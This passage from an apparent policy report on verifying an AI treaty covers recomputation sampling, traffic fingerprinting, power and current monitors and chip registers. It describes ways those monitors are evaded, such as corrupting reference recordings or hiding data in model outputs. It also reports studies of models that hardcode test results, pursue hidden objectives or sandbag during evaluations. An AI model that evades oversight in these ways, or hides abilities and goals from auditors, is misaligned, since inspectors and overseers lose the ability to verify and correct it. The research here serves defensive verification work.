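Suppose the hospital company divides its six-day run into 10,000 segments of about 52 seconds each and commits to every checkpoint. The inspector then picks 300 segments at random and recomputes them on trusted machines. If a share *p* of the segments is false, each pick misses the false ones with probability 1 − *p*, so she finds at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. For *p* = 1%, that is about 95%. If only one of the 10,000 segments is false, she finds it about 3% of the time.

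| Share of segments that are false | Chance of detection with 300 checks | With 3,000 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | Over 99.9% | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 95% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 26% | About 30,000 |

The table assumes a run with far more segments than checks, so the number of checks needed for a given share of false segments doesn't depend on the run's length. Recomputing 300 of the hospital company's 10,000 segments takes 3% of the original computing, or about nine days on 20 trusted H100s. But if exactly one segment is false, the verifier would have to recompute 9,500 segments for a 95% chance of finding it, which takes almost as much computing as repeating the whole run.

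Short segments also take up a lot of storage. Ten thousand checkpoints of one terabyte each fill ten petabytes, more than a thousand times as much as the daily copies.

A developer gains nothing by skipping 52 seconds of training, but it could use a single false segment to conceal a switch to weights from an entirely different run. This is why Jia and colleagues look at the largest changes first, and why Choi and colleagues want tests that take little compute, so that the verifier can test every segment and recompute only the suspicious ones.

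### Auditing fine-tuning

Jin and colleagues calculated detection rates for different kinds of cheating in AFTUNE. This system is for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model (train it further on the customer's own data) without seeing the weights. AFTUNE divides the training run into blocks, both by training step and by layer, the stages through which a neural network processes its input. One block might cover four neighbouring layers during eight training steps. The cloud company commits to the numbers that enter and leave each block. Later the customer picks blocks, and protected hardware at the cloud company (confidential computing) recomputes them without revealing the weights. The hardware's memory is too small for a whole large model but can hold a single block.

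For Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion weights, and a fine-tuning job with 2,048 examples, Jin and colleagues calculated these chances of detection:

| What the cloud company did | Blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped half the training steps | 5%, at random | 99.3% |
| Skipped a quarter of the steps | 5%, at random | 87.3% |
| Poisoned 10% of the data | 20%, at random | 35.9% |
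| Poisoned 10% of the data | 10% of the blocks where data enters | 97.8% |
| Altered 10% of the weights at a single step | 50%, at random | 50.0% |

A company that cuts corners leaves false blocks throughout its records, so a few checks are enough to catch it. Deliberate tampering may affect only a handful of blocks, but the customer can still find them if she knows where to look, as the fourth row shows. This works only if the company has committed to all its records before it can guess which blocks she will check.

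In tests with a 14-billion-weight model, keeping the records slowed training by 11% to 28%, depending on block size. The records took up at least 179 gigabytes for 2,048 examples. At that rate, a million examples would need about 87 terabytes.

An inspector would have a harder job than AFTUNE's customer. The customer supplies the training data, so she notices at once if the company changes it. She also accepts the published fingerprint of the original model as a trusted starting point. An inspector knows the data only from the developer's declaration, and may want to check the history of the original model too.

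### Rounding and tolerance

So far, a recomputed segment has only had to end "close enough" to the declared checkpoint. It usually can't match exactly, because computers round their results, and the order in which they add numbers affects the rounding. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. AI chips split large sums into parts that they work on at the same time, and the order of addition can differ from one run to the next.

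In training, each small difference carries over into the next step. Jia and colleagues measured the effect on an image-recognition network that trained for 78,000 steps. When they repeated a single step, the result differed from the original by at most about 0.001 of the distance between two independently trained networks. When they repeated the whole run with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order, the result differed by about 0.96 of that distance, almost as much as an unrelated network would. Software settings that remove some of the randomness reduced this to 0.57, but they slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point.

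A verifier therefore has to restart from a saved checkpoint every so often and accept any result within a set tolerance. If she sets it too tight, she will accuse honest developers. For example, if an honest segment fails one time in a thousand, 300 checks will produce at least one false alarm about 26% of the time, which could be dangerous between hostile states. If she sets it too loose, more than one set of weights will pass. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) explains that this can happen because the comparison reduces a huge number of weights to one distance.

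Whether a developer could hide anything harmful in that gap depends on the precision of the numbers. In Jin and colleagues' tests of training, the rounding errors were orders of magnitude smaller than the weight changes that known poisoning attacks needed. But when a finished model ran in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, some deliberate changes were about as small as the rounding errors, so no tolerance could separate the two. With 32-bit numbers, the errors were three to four orders of magnitude smaller and clearly distinguishable from deliberate changes, but these numbers take up twice as much memory.

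Eliminating the differences altogether would be better, and this now looks realistic for running models. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) report in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that many fast systems already give bit-for-bit identical results when the hardware, software and grouping of requests are the same. They also point to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which in 2026 released software that achieves this for a leading model, supposedly with little loss of speed. The verifier would then need either the same hardware as the developer or an exact simulation of it, and the developer would have to log far more detail about each computation.

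### Is the inspected model the one in use?

A true training record for the hospital model doesn't show that hospitals are using that model. To test this, an inspector can take a question a hospital asked, run it through the inspected weights, and compare the result with the answer the hospital received. She can't rely on the company to report that answer truthfully, so she needs her own record of what left the building.

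Cankaya and colleagues have designed a device that would sit on the cables connecting a data centre to the outside world and take fingerprints of everything that passes in either direction. The verifier receives only these fingerprints, and the developer has to store the data behind them. Months later, the verifier names a few fingerprints. The developer sends the matching questions and answers to a secure facility, which recomputes the answers without showing the verifier their content. If the developer served the answers with a different model, the recomputed answers should not match the originals.

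Sampling works here as it does for training. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that checking 3,200 random records gives a 96% chance of catching a developer who misreports one record in a thousand, however much traffic there is.

The design tries to avoid any processor that both sides have to trust. The fingerprints travel to the verifier through an optical fibre, and a passive splitter gives the developer a copy of the light, so the developer can confirm that nothing else is leaving. The device also overwrites unused fields in each packet and sends the packets on a fixed schedule, because a developer could hide messages in the fields or the timing. When the device needs random numbers, each side contributes half of the randomness, so neither can control the outcome.

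Nobody has yet built the device. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation that handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, more than 2,500 times as much. They argue that existing equipment already does each part of the job at full speed. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

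Cankaya and colleagues leave the recomputation of answers to other researchers, and mention DiFR, a 2025 method by Karvonen and colleagues for checking a model's output despite rounding differences. Recomputing an answer is difficult because a language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random. If the developer has to fix the random numbers in advance, the verifier can repeat the choices, and the result is uncertain only where two tokens are so close that rounding decides between them. Cankaya and colleagues also cite a 2025 measurement by Rinberg and colleagues on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion weights. Under such checks, a dishonest operator could hide about 0.1 bits of information per token in the model's answers, less than 0.5% of what it could hide without the checks.

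Even this could be too much at a very large site. In the worst case that Cankaya and colleagues consider, 200,000 chips each produce 2,000 tokens per second, and the answers could carry 40 megabits of hidden information per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The tolerance could also make a substituted model harder to detect. Checks would quickly reveal a quite different model, but a slightly altered version of the inspected one might produce answers that differ no more than rounding would explain.

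Recording traffic also reveals only what crosses the monitored cables, so it works only if inspectors have physically ruled out every other connection. It doesn't prevent secret work whose results stay inside the building. That may be acceptable for a hospital service, because the answers have to reach the hospitals. It is less reassuring if the company uses a second model only for its own AI research on the same site.

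### MIRI's list of approved techniques

Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would also check the code that developers report for training runs above 10²² FLOP against the draft's list of approved techniques. They would treat an unapproved method as evidence of banned research.

The list makes the inspector's job easier because she only has to decide whether a method is on it, not whether the method is dangerous. It also helps her detect work outside the declared run. If the hospital company's code contains an unfamiliar and efficient training method, somebody must have developed it, possibly in runs too small to report. By the MIRI team's figures, 16 H100s take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, so a small group could experiment quite a lot below the threshold.

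The list is only as useful as the evidence that the company used the code it reported. Without recomputation, the inspector would be approving whatever the company chose to show her. She would also have to decide when a modified technique counts as a new one. Engineers adjust their methods all the time, so an honest company could be accused of banned research over a minor improvement.

### Runs that nobody declared

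Shavit acknowledges that a company could publish genuine transcripts of its large training runs and still train other models in secret. A verifier can narrow the possibilities through what Scher and Thiergart call "compute accounting", which means checking the record of everything the chips have done and working out whether enough chip time is left over for a violation. They consider this difficult, partly because it requires data centres that both sides trust to rerun the work, which they call "a tall order".

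Even if the inspector recomputes the hospital company's declared run in full and every number matches, the eighty-odd days remain unexplained. They would be enough for about seven runs at the MIRI draft's limit, not counting any chips in a building she doesn't know about.

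## Inspecting for undeclared computing

To account for the missing eighty days, the inspector needs evidence about the chips themselves. At a site she knows about, she can start with the electricity supply, because chips can't compute without drawing power. To find a site she doesn't know about, she has to trace chips from the factories that make them.

### What a power meter can rule out

Every arithmetic operation uses some energy, so the energy a site consumes limits how much computing it can have done. A meter on the supply cable also needs no help from the operator's chips or software, which is why Baker and colleagues included power meters in their six layers. Roughly,

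power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead,

where the overhead is what the equipment draws when it isn't computing. If every operation used the same energy, the inspector could subtract the overhead, divide by that energy and know how much computing took place.

But the energy per operation varies a great deal. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured it on the A100, an older Nvidia chip, and found that it varied by a factor of about 25 across the operations tested. Most of the difference came from the number format, since multiplying 32-bit numbers takes far more circuitry than multiplying 8-bit ones. Even within one format, energy use varied by a factor of almost two depending on which numbers the chip multiplied, because transistors use energy when they switch and some numbers cause more switching. The chip's voltage also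 matters, perhaps by a factor of 1.5, but that figure comes from general physics because the researchers couldn't control the clock speed on their machine.

The same meter reading can therefore come from a little computing that uses a lot of energy per operation or a lot of computing that uses little. Kimpson and colleagues define β as the largest amount of hidden computation consistent with a power trace, as a share of the machine's declared capacity. Declared capacity is the work the machine could do by running the declared kind of work at full speed for the whole period. If β is 0.2 at a site with 1,000 chips, hidden work could equal up to the full output of 200 of them.

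Hidden work has to fit within both the energy and the time that the declared work leaves over, so β is the smaller of two quantities:

- energy: *h* × (*r*ₕᵢ − *r*ₗₒ) / *r*꜀ + Δ*E* / (*r*꜀ × *C*)
- time: (1 − *h*) × γ

Here *h* is the share of capacity that the declared work takes up, and *r*ₕᵢ and *r*ₗₒ are the most and the least energy per operation that this work could plausibly need. The least energy a hidden operation can use is *r*꜀, the uncertainty in the overhead energy is Δ*E*, and the machine's declared capacity in operations is *C*. The factor γ is how many times faster the hidden work can run than the declared work.

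When a machine does more declared work, hidden work is easier to conceal because the inspector has to allow for more energy use, but there is also less time for it. On the A100, the energy and time limits on hidden work are equal when declared 16-bit work takes up 42% of capacity. That leaves 58% of the time for hidden work, and 8-bit work can run twice as fast, so β is 0.58 × 2 = 1.16. β can exceed one because the hidden 8-bit operations run faster than the declared 16-bit ones.

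This worst case assumes that every uncertain quantity takes its most unfavourable value at once, which may not be physically possible. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also ran pairs of jobs on a real A100 that used the same total energy, one honest and one with hidden work added. The hidden work reached 0.41 of the chip's capacity. If an inspector has a perfect meter and can confirm the number format of the declared work, but knows nothing else, the worst case is between 0.41 and 1.16, and even the lower figure is far too high for a treaty.

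Further information would help her considerably. Each row here adds a condition to those above it:

| What the inspector knows or assumes | Worst-case β |
|---|---|
| The declared work ran in its declared number format | 1.16 |
| How much energy that work needs, from rerunning it on her own chips | 0.34 |
| Hidden operations need at least as much energy as those in two tested pieces of a language model | 0.071 |
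| The chip was loaded and working throughout, so its overhead was not that of a cold chip | 0.059 |

Rerunning the work helps only if the inspector also knows the clock speed at which the operator's chips ran. Nobody has a deployable way to observe that, though an antenna beside the rack might eventually pick it up from a chip's electromagnetic emissions. Without the clock speed, β stays at about 1. The condition about hidden operations is an assumption about the cheater that the inspector can't check. So 0.059 describes what power metering might achieve with better tools and against a fairly predictable opponent.

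Even then, an operator could hide the capacity of 5,900 chips at a site of 100,000. If they were H100s, they would need about two days to complete the smallest new training run that the MIRI draft bans. This estimate scales up a result for one chip, and the real figure for a large site could be higher. Kimpson and colleagues offer no bound for whole facilities, because an operator can divide work between chips in many ways and a building's meter also records energy used for cooling and lost in power conversion. They also read the energy from a counter inside the chip, which would not be acceptable in a real inspection.

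A power meter is more useful when the operator says its chips were idle, because *h* is then zero and only the uncertainty about overhead could conceal work. With the A100 figures, hidden work as energy-intensive as the tested language model could use at most about 5% of capacity. Over eighty days, the hospital company's 1,000 chips could hide about 4,200 chip-days this way, roughly a third of what the smallest banned run needs. If the hidden operations used as little energy as possible, they could take up 26% of capacity, enough for one such run. The meter would still rule out most of the seven runs that the chips could otherwise have completed.

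The MIRI draft requires the operator to switch off a group of chips if inspectors can't get enough assurance about what the chips are doing. Inspectors then verify that the chips stay off.

### Recognising declared work from the current

An inspector can also check what kind of work a chip is doing from its electricity supply. Training and answering questions load a chip differently, which shows in the rapid rise and fall of the current. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this with a coil around the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 chip. The coil sampled the current about 200,000 times a second, and the recordings total 23.4 hours.

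The usual approach is to show a classifier many examples of permitted and forbidden work. Kimpson cites two earlier classifiers that were right 97% and 98% of the time in ordinary tests, but one of them caught only 43% of the windows when the operator disguised training in a way it had not been trained on. A verifier can't collect examples of every disguise in advance, so Kimpson tried a monitor that learns only what declared work looks like:

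1. The verifier records the chip while it does each kind of declared work. In the test these were reading prompts, generating answers and standing idle.
2. A statistical model learns from these recordings and gives every five-second window of current a score for how unlike them it is.
3. The verifier uses separate recordings of declared work to set a threshold that 5% of their windows exceed.
4. The monitor raises an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

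On the test day, Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, among declared work. The monitor had been given no examples of training. It detected all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. In separate recordings with five kinds of disguise, it flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training.

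The detection result is slightly weaker than it sounds because an alarm was already on when 47 of the 188 episodes began. The median delay covers only episodes that set off a new alarm. The false-alarm result is also limited because the chip was idle for about 8.35 of the 8.8 hours, leaving less than half an hour of declared question-answering. The monitor raised no alarms in that time, but the test was too short to rule out a rate of six false alarms an hour.

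An alarm means only that the chip is doing something undeclared. Ordinary scientific calculations kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time. Those alarms are correct if the operator has promised to declare everything, but an honest operator who forgets to declare a weather model will look the same as one who is secretly training an AI.

### When the reference recording is wrong

The monitor depends on recordings of declared work, which come from the operator's own chip. If the recordings are incomplete, the monitor may fail in a way that an inspector would notice at once. In one test, Kimpson left idling and prompt-reading out of the recordings, and the monitor was useless because it was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip was idle.

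In a silent failure, the monitor misses hidden training and raises no alarms on declared work, so it appears to be working perfectly. This happened when Kimpson left idling out of the recordings that the model learned from but kept it in the ones that set the threshold. The model rated idling as unusual, which raised the threshold so much that training fell below it too, and the monitor missed all 188 episodes.

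Training during the recordings can have the same effect. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 windows that set the threshold, the monitor no longer detected any part of the hidden run that most resembled declared work. When training made up 7% of the material the model learned from, the monitor accepted another run of the same kind as normal. Neither change would have caused extra alarms to warn the inspector.

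An inspector can test the monitor by running work that she knows to be training. This exposes the fault in the monitor with the missing idle recordings, which flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training windows, but not in the one with 18 corrupted windows, which still flagged over 99% of ordinary training while missing the better-hidden run. Her test cases therefore have to resemble declared work as closely as the hidden work she is worried about does. Inspectors also need to witness the reference recordings and repeat them over several days. In a smaller check, a monitor that used recordings from a single day flagged 29% of the same declared work on other days.

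Kimpson's model had 168 million weights, while the model in the earlier storage example had 500 billion, about 3,000 times as many. Large training runs use thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, and the test did not cover such a cluster or a single probe shared by several chips. The declared work came from one model, but a commercial data centre may serve dozens under changing demand, and each kind of work would need its own reference recordings. The disguises were also fixed in advance, but a government trying to get past the monitor would adapt to it.

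### False alarms at a large site

One false alarm in 8.8 hours is manageable for one chip. At the same rate, 100,000 separately monitored chips would raise about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Busy chips could raise far more. The short test of question-answering can't rule out a rate as high as 6.3 an hour per chip, which would produce 630,000 an hour across all the chips. No inspectorate could investigate even 11,000 alarms an hour, so the verifier has to pool them.

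Pooling works because a large training run needs many chips at once, while false alarms should mostly be scattered. At Kimpson's rate, the hospital company's 1,000 chips would raise about two false alarms a minute. If these were independent, fifteen or more would begin within the same minute about once in a thousand years. If 100 chips started hidden training together, about 100 alarms would begin within seconds. The inspector could ignore single alarms, investigate clusters, and separately check any chip whose alarm lasts a long time.

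However, false alarms will sometimes occur in clusters. A software update, a new model or a cooling failure could change the current on every chip in the building. The verifier would need advance notice of such changes, and new reference recordings after many of them. The larger a cluster of alarms must be to count as suspicious, the more chips can do undeclared work without an investigation.

Checks of this kind would be used with other measures, and a verifier could compare their alarms with recorded network traffic. Scher and colleagues list them alongside on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, recomputation and controls inside the chips. They would also let inspectors limit the speed of connections between chips, because training normally needs far more communication than running a finished model. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* notes that such limits may slow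 reinforcement learning less, since much of it consists of running the model on practice tasks, which needs little communication between machines.

### Making unregistered chips a violation

These sensors can't detect anything in a building where nobody has installed them, so the verifier has to find secret sites by looking for the chips. The MIRI draft makes this easier because it bans clusters above 16 H100-equivalents outside declared sites. An inspector who finds 200 unregistered H100s in a warehouse has therefore found a violation, and doesn't need to know what the chips computed or whether they were switched on.

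Each state would have 120 days to submit a register of its chips, listing their location, type, number and any serial numbers, and would update it at least every 90 days. The state would also give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had overseen their destruction, because otherwise an operator could report working chips as scrap.

Inspectors could then count the chips at a declared site, compare the serial numbers with the register, and compare the register with the manufacturer's sales records. For a whole country, the calculation is

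missing chips = chips made or imported − chips exported − chips destroyed − chips counted at declared sites.

Inspection is most reliable for new chips, because so few companies can make them. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and Taiwan's TSMC has about 90% of the market for making the most advanced processors. Probably only two or three plants have the type of production line that makes most AI chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate the specialised memory. The draft treaty would have inspectors follow each chip from fabrication through testing and assembly to its installation in a declared site. China's own chip industry is a growing exception, and inspectors would need equal access to its factories.

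Records are much less reliable for chips that companies sold before the treaty. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. The maker's records may correctly show who first bought these chips but not where they are now. Even if records were 99% accurate, 100,000 chips could be missing in a world with ten million AI chips.

### Looking for secret data centres

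Large data centres are hard to hide. An H100 draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling. That takes substations and transmission lines, which are visible from space, and the waste heat shows up in thermal images. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. An operator could put the chips in a building that already has a reason to use a lot of power, so the draft's plan includes visits to places such as aluminium smelters.

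Smaller sites are harder to find, and they can still complete a banned run quickly. This table combines the MIRI team's estimates of both:

| H100-equivalents at one site | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Evidence the MIRI team expects foreign verifiers to find very useful | When the MIRI team expects registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Satellite images, power use, chip sales records, inspections, whistleblowers | Day 1 |
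| 10,000 | About 28 hours | The same, plus monitoring of the black market | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Sales records, black market, inspections, whistleblowers | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Sales records, black market, inspections, whistleblowers | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Sales records, black market, whistleblowers | Year 2 |

The ratings in the table are the MIRI team's judgements, and nobody has tested them by trying to find hidden chips. They suggest that sites with around 1,000 chips are the most difficult. Satellite images are only somewhat useful at that size, and power data no longer helps much because the chips draw less than a megawatt. Yet such a site needs only twelve days to complete a banned run. Smaller clusters are even harder to find, but they take much longer to complete such a run.

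The timetable also conflicts with the draft's own rules. States have 120 days to complete their registers, but Scher and colleagues at MIRI don't expect clusters of about 16 chips to be registered until the second year. A verifier who treated every late discovery as cheating would accuse many honest governments. But a state that was hiding chips could claim that it had overlooked them. Scher and colleagues consider a staged deadline, with the largest sites first, and acknowledge that it would give states more opportunity to hide chips.

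### Inspecting a suspected site

Indirect evidence can identify a suspicious building, but inspectors have to go inside to confirm what it contains. Scher and colleagues think they would recognize a data center immediately, since its server racks and industrial cooling are distinctive. Under the draft agreement, any party could request a challenge inspection. The inspected state would have 24 hours to open the site, and during that time foreign officials could watch the building and search people and vehicles as they left. Both the inspected state and the requesting state would have to approve the inspectors.

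The delay of up to 24 hours matters less for hardware than for data. It would be difficult to remove thousands of servers in a day while officials are searching vehicles, and even harder to remove the cooling and power equipment, but files can be deleted much faster. An inspector who arrives after a day can still expect to learn whether the building held a large data centre, but she may not learn what it was used for. At a secret site, finding the data centre is enough, because leaving it unregistered breaks the registration rule. At a declared site, that may not be enough, and she would have to rely on measurements the verifier had already collected.

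Inspectors need other evidence to narrow the search first because they are limited to 20 visits per country each year. Suppose there is one secret site among 400 buildings that could each hold 1,000 chips. Visiting 20 of them at random would give inspectors a 5% chance of finding it. If sales records and a tip-off reduced the list to 40 buildings, the chance would be 50%.

A challenge inspection also requires a state that is willing to make an accusation. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. They report that states tend not to call formal challenge inspections when a great power backs the violator. The MIRI draft is particularly exposed to this problem because it gives the United States and China vetoes, which either country could use to protect an ally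 as well as itself.

They propose continuous monitoring of power grids, chip exports and cloud services. An inspection would start automatically whenever the data showed an agreed kind of anomaly, so no state would have to accuse another. A trigger might be a shipment of chips that never reached its declared destination, or a smelter that used more electricity in a month than its metal production could explain.

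Triggers would remove the political obstacle, but the parties would have to agree in advance on what counts as an anomaly. One false alarm a month in a country would use up 12 of the 20 visits, while a trigger set to fire only on very large anomalies would miss sites with 1,000 chips. Triggers also need data that the suspected government can't falsify, which may rule out national grid records. Satellite images would be safer, as would chip makers' records, at least where the factory is in another country.

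The proposal came out of a two-day research event. The dataset describes what treaties provided for but doesn't show which provisions caught cheats. It does help in deciding who should inspect. Treaties between two states used inspectors from the other side 95% of the time, while treaties with many members used inspectors from an international institution about ten times as often as two-party treaties did. Institutional inspectors also relied on remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by a rival state. The MIRI draft combines the two models, with a shared technical body and separate American and Chinese verification efforts.

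Any new inspectorate would have trouble hiring. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies earn $500,000 to $3 million. Counting chips doesn't require such an engineer, but interpreting an unusual electrical current trace or an unfamiliar training program might. This is another reason to base inspections as much as possible on what hardware is present.

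### What the hidden chips could do

Some chips will escape monitoring. Aaron Scher, the first-named writer of the MIRI draft, has guessed that the total would be between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents, though he stresses that nobody knows. Owners might have hidden some of these chips before the treaty began, and others might be gaming chips that someone had collected and adapted. He expects the number to fall as chips wear out, and thinks it could probably become low enough not to be a major concern.

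Even the bottom of that range represents a lot of computing. By the draft's definition, an H100 can perform 990 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit format. Real training runs don't keep chips fully busy, so suppose that the hidden chips achieve 40% of this. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so 10,000 of them could perform

10,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Comparison | FLOP | How many times over the hidden chips could do it in a year |
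|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft's limit for further training of an older model | 10²³ | 1,250 |
| MIRI draft's limit for a new training run | 10²⁴ | 125 |
| DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model from 2024 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 42 |
| DeepSeek-R1, its successor trained to reason step by step | 4 × 10²⁴ | 31 |
| gpt-oss-120B, a model OpenAI released openly in 2025 | 5 × 10²⁴ | 25 |
| Threshold in California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | 1.25 |

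Scher and colleagues cite the estimates used here for the three models. They described DeepSeek-V3 as close to the state of the art in August 2025, and the hidden chips could train a model of that size in under nine days. With 500,000 chips, the annual total would be about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The 40% assumption is cautious compared with the MIRI team's timings, for which the team assumes 50% utilisation in a faster 8-bit format. At that rate, 10,000 chips would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year.

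This overstates the danger if the hidden chips are scattered. Scher's guess covers every chip that escapes monitoring, and 10,000 chips spread across a thousand places can't easily train one large model. A state would have to bring them together, and Scher and colleagues believe intelligence agencies can find a single site with about 10,000 H100s. Ten sites with 1,000 chips each would be harder to detect, and each could still reach the draft's limit for a new run in about a month at 40% utilisation.

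The verifier's chance of finding a secret project depends heavily on how long the project has to last. Suppose all her evidence together gives her a 20% chance of finding a secret site in any given month. Her chance of finding it within a year would be about 93%. But 10,000 chips need only about three days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, and her chance of finding the site in that time would be about 2%. The 20% is invented, and nobody has measured the real value, but a lower figure would make the short run even harder to catch.

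Missing one short training run might not be a disaster, because Scher and colleagues left room for error by setting the limit below the level at which they would expect 2025 training methods to produce a dangerous model. A secret project that wanted to go far beyond existing models would probably have to run for months, which gives inspectors and satellites more time to find it. The margin for error would shrink if researchers found ways to train the same model with fewer chips, and much of that research may use too few chips for any of these methods to detect.

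## Auditing what the finished system would do

Even after accounting for every chip and confirming that the hospital company's declaration is true and complete, an inspector doesn't know what the model will do. The model may have a dangerous skill that nobody tested for, or a goal that isn't in the declaration.

An audit can miss such a danger because the developer deceives the auditor, for instance by leaving out tests that went badly. The system can also deceive them both by behaving well whenever it recognises a test. Even without deception, the audit can fail because neither the developer nor the auditor understands the system well enough to see the problem. Stricter inspection helps against a lying developer, but much less against a deceptive or poorly understood system.

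### Why weights are not a blueprint

An inspector who has the hospital model's weights can compute how it will respond to any question she thinks of, but the file doesn't show which questions would expose a problem. An engineer can check a bridge against its blueprint because a designer chose every beam for a purpose and wrote down the load it should carry. Nobody chose the model's weights one by one, and a single weight can play a part in a huge number of unrelated answers.

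Researchers can learn somewhat more by studying *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes an input. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to detect one property from the activations, such as whether the model is lying. A *sparse autoencoder* breaks the activations down into a long list of features, many of which match something a person can name.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tried a sparse autoencoder on a model that secretly cheated. When a programming problem was impossible, the model wrote the expected test results into its code and presented this as a full solution. The autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, which was a clue, but the AI agent running the audit kept asking generic questions about puzzles and coding and failed to identify the cheating.

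### What each level of access adds

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need much more than the ability to question a model. They distinguish four kinds of access:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it lets her do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers to her questions | Run standard tests and search for questions that produce harmful answers |
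| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Use that information to guide the search |
| White-box | The weights and activations, and the ability to train the model further | Calculate which changes to a question are most likely to cause a failure, study the activations, and bring out dormant skills through training |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, internal test results and technical help from staff | Trace a problem to its source and concentrate on what the developer didn't test |

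Testing can reveal a failure if a question happens to trigger it, but it can't show that no failures remain. Casper and colleagues point out that, without further assumptions, no finite number of questions can guarantee anything about a system, and theoretical work shows that no practical amount of testing will find some deliberately planted behaviours. Black-box tests also depend on which questions the auditor chooses, and a developer who knows them in advance can correct the answers without correcting the model.

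Access to a system's internals can support stronger conclusions than questioning it alone. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may be giving political answers that users want to hear. An auditor who can only question the chatbot can collect conversations in which it doesn't do this. If she can also see its activations, and no classifier can predict from them whether a user is conservative or liberal, she has much better evidence that the chatbot isn't adjusting its answers to users' politics.

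*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least black-box access, because questioning works on any type of model, carries fewer risks than deeper access, and is guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice. Under a treaty, that guarantee holds only if the auditor is questioning the model actually in use and the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

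*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures how much deeper access helps auditors. In one experiment, a dishonest developer took the auditor's question but reported the model's response to a different input. A detector had to spot the false responses from small models it had never seen. Goyal and colleagues scored the detector by AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen dishonest response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

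When the detector had access only to the models' final answers, its performance stayed at about 0.50 regardless of how much data and computing power it had. Adding the raw scores behind those answers raised performance by 0.08, and adding the models' internal layers raised it by about another 0.11, to roughly 0.69 on average. Full access therefore helped a great deal but still left many false responses undetected.

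They also trained detectors to recognise lies by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. Without internal access, a detector trained on 3,000 example replies scored 0.90. With access to a single internal layer, a detector scored 0.92 after training on 100 examples and 0.98 after 3,000. Access to more layers added little, which suggests that a developer and an auditor could sometimes settle for partial access.

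The detectors did far worse on kinds of lies they hadn't trained on. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for one kind of lie the score was no better than chance on two of the models. Adding training examples usually made this worse. An inspector looking for an unknown goal can't know in advance which lies her detector should learn from, so the lower scores are more relevant to a treaty.

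### Searching for a planted objective

In a blind audit, one group trains a model to have a hidden objective, and another group, which doesn't know the objective, tries to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known example. During post-training, developers often use a *reward model*, an automated scorer that grades a model's answers. Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models and conceal that it was doing so.

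Sheshadri and colleagues report that four teams then looked for the hidden objective and three found it. The successful teams had the model's weights and training data. They tried to trick the model in conversation, studied its activations, and searched the data. The team that failed could only send the model questions.

This is encouraging, but the auditors had an advantage that an inspector might lack. The objective came partly from documents in the training data, and the teams with access to that data knew it was genuine. A developer that planted a goal could declare different data, so this kind of audit depends on commitments and recomputation to establish which data the developer used.

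A later experiment went much worse for the auditors. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test. Detecting it matters for any treaty rule that depends on what a system can do. A team of three or four people trained five models, two that sandbagged and three that were honest. The team could also give any of the five odd but harmless habits to confuse the auditors.

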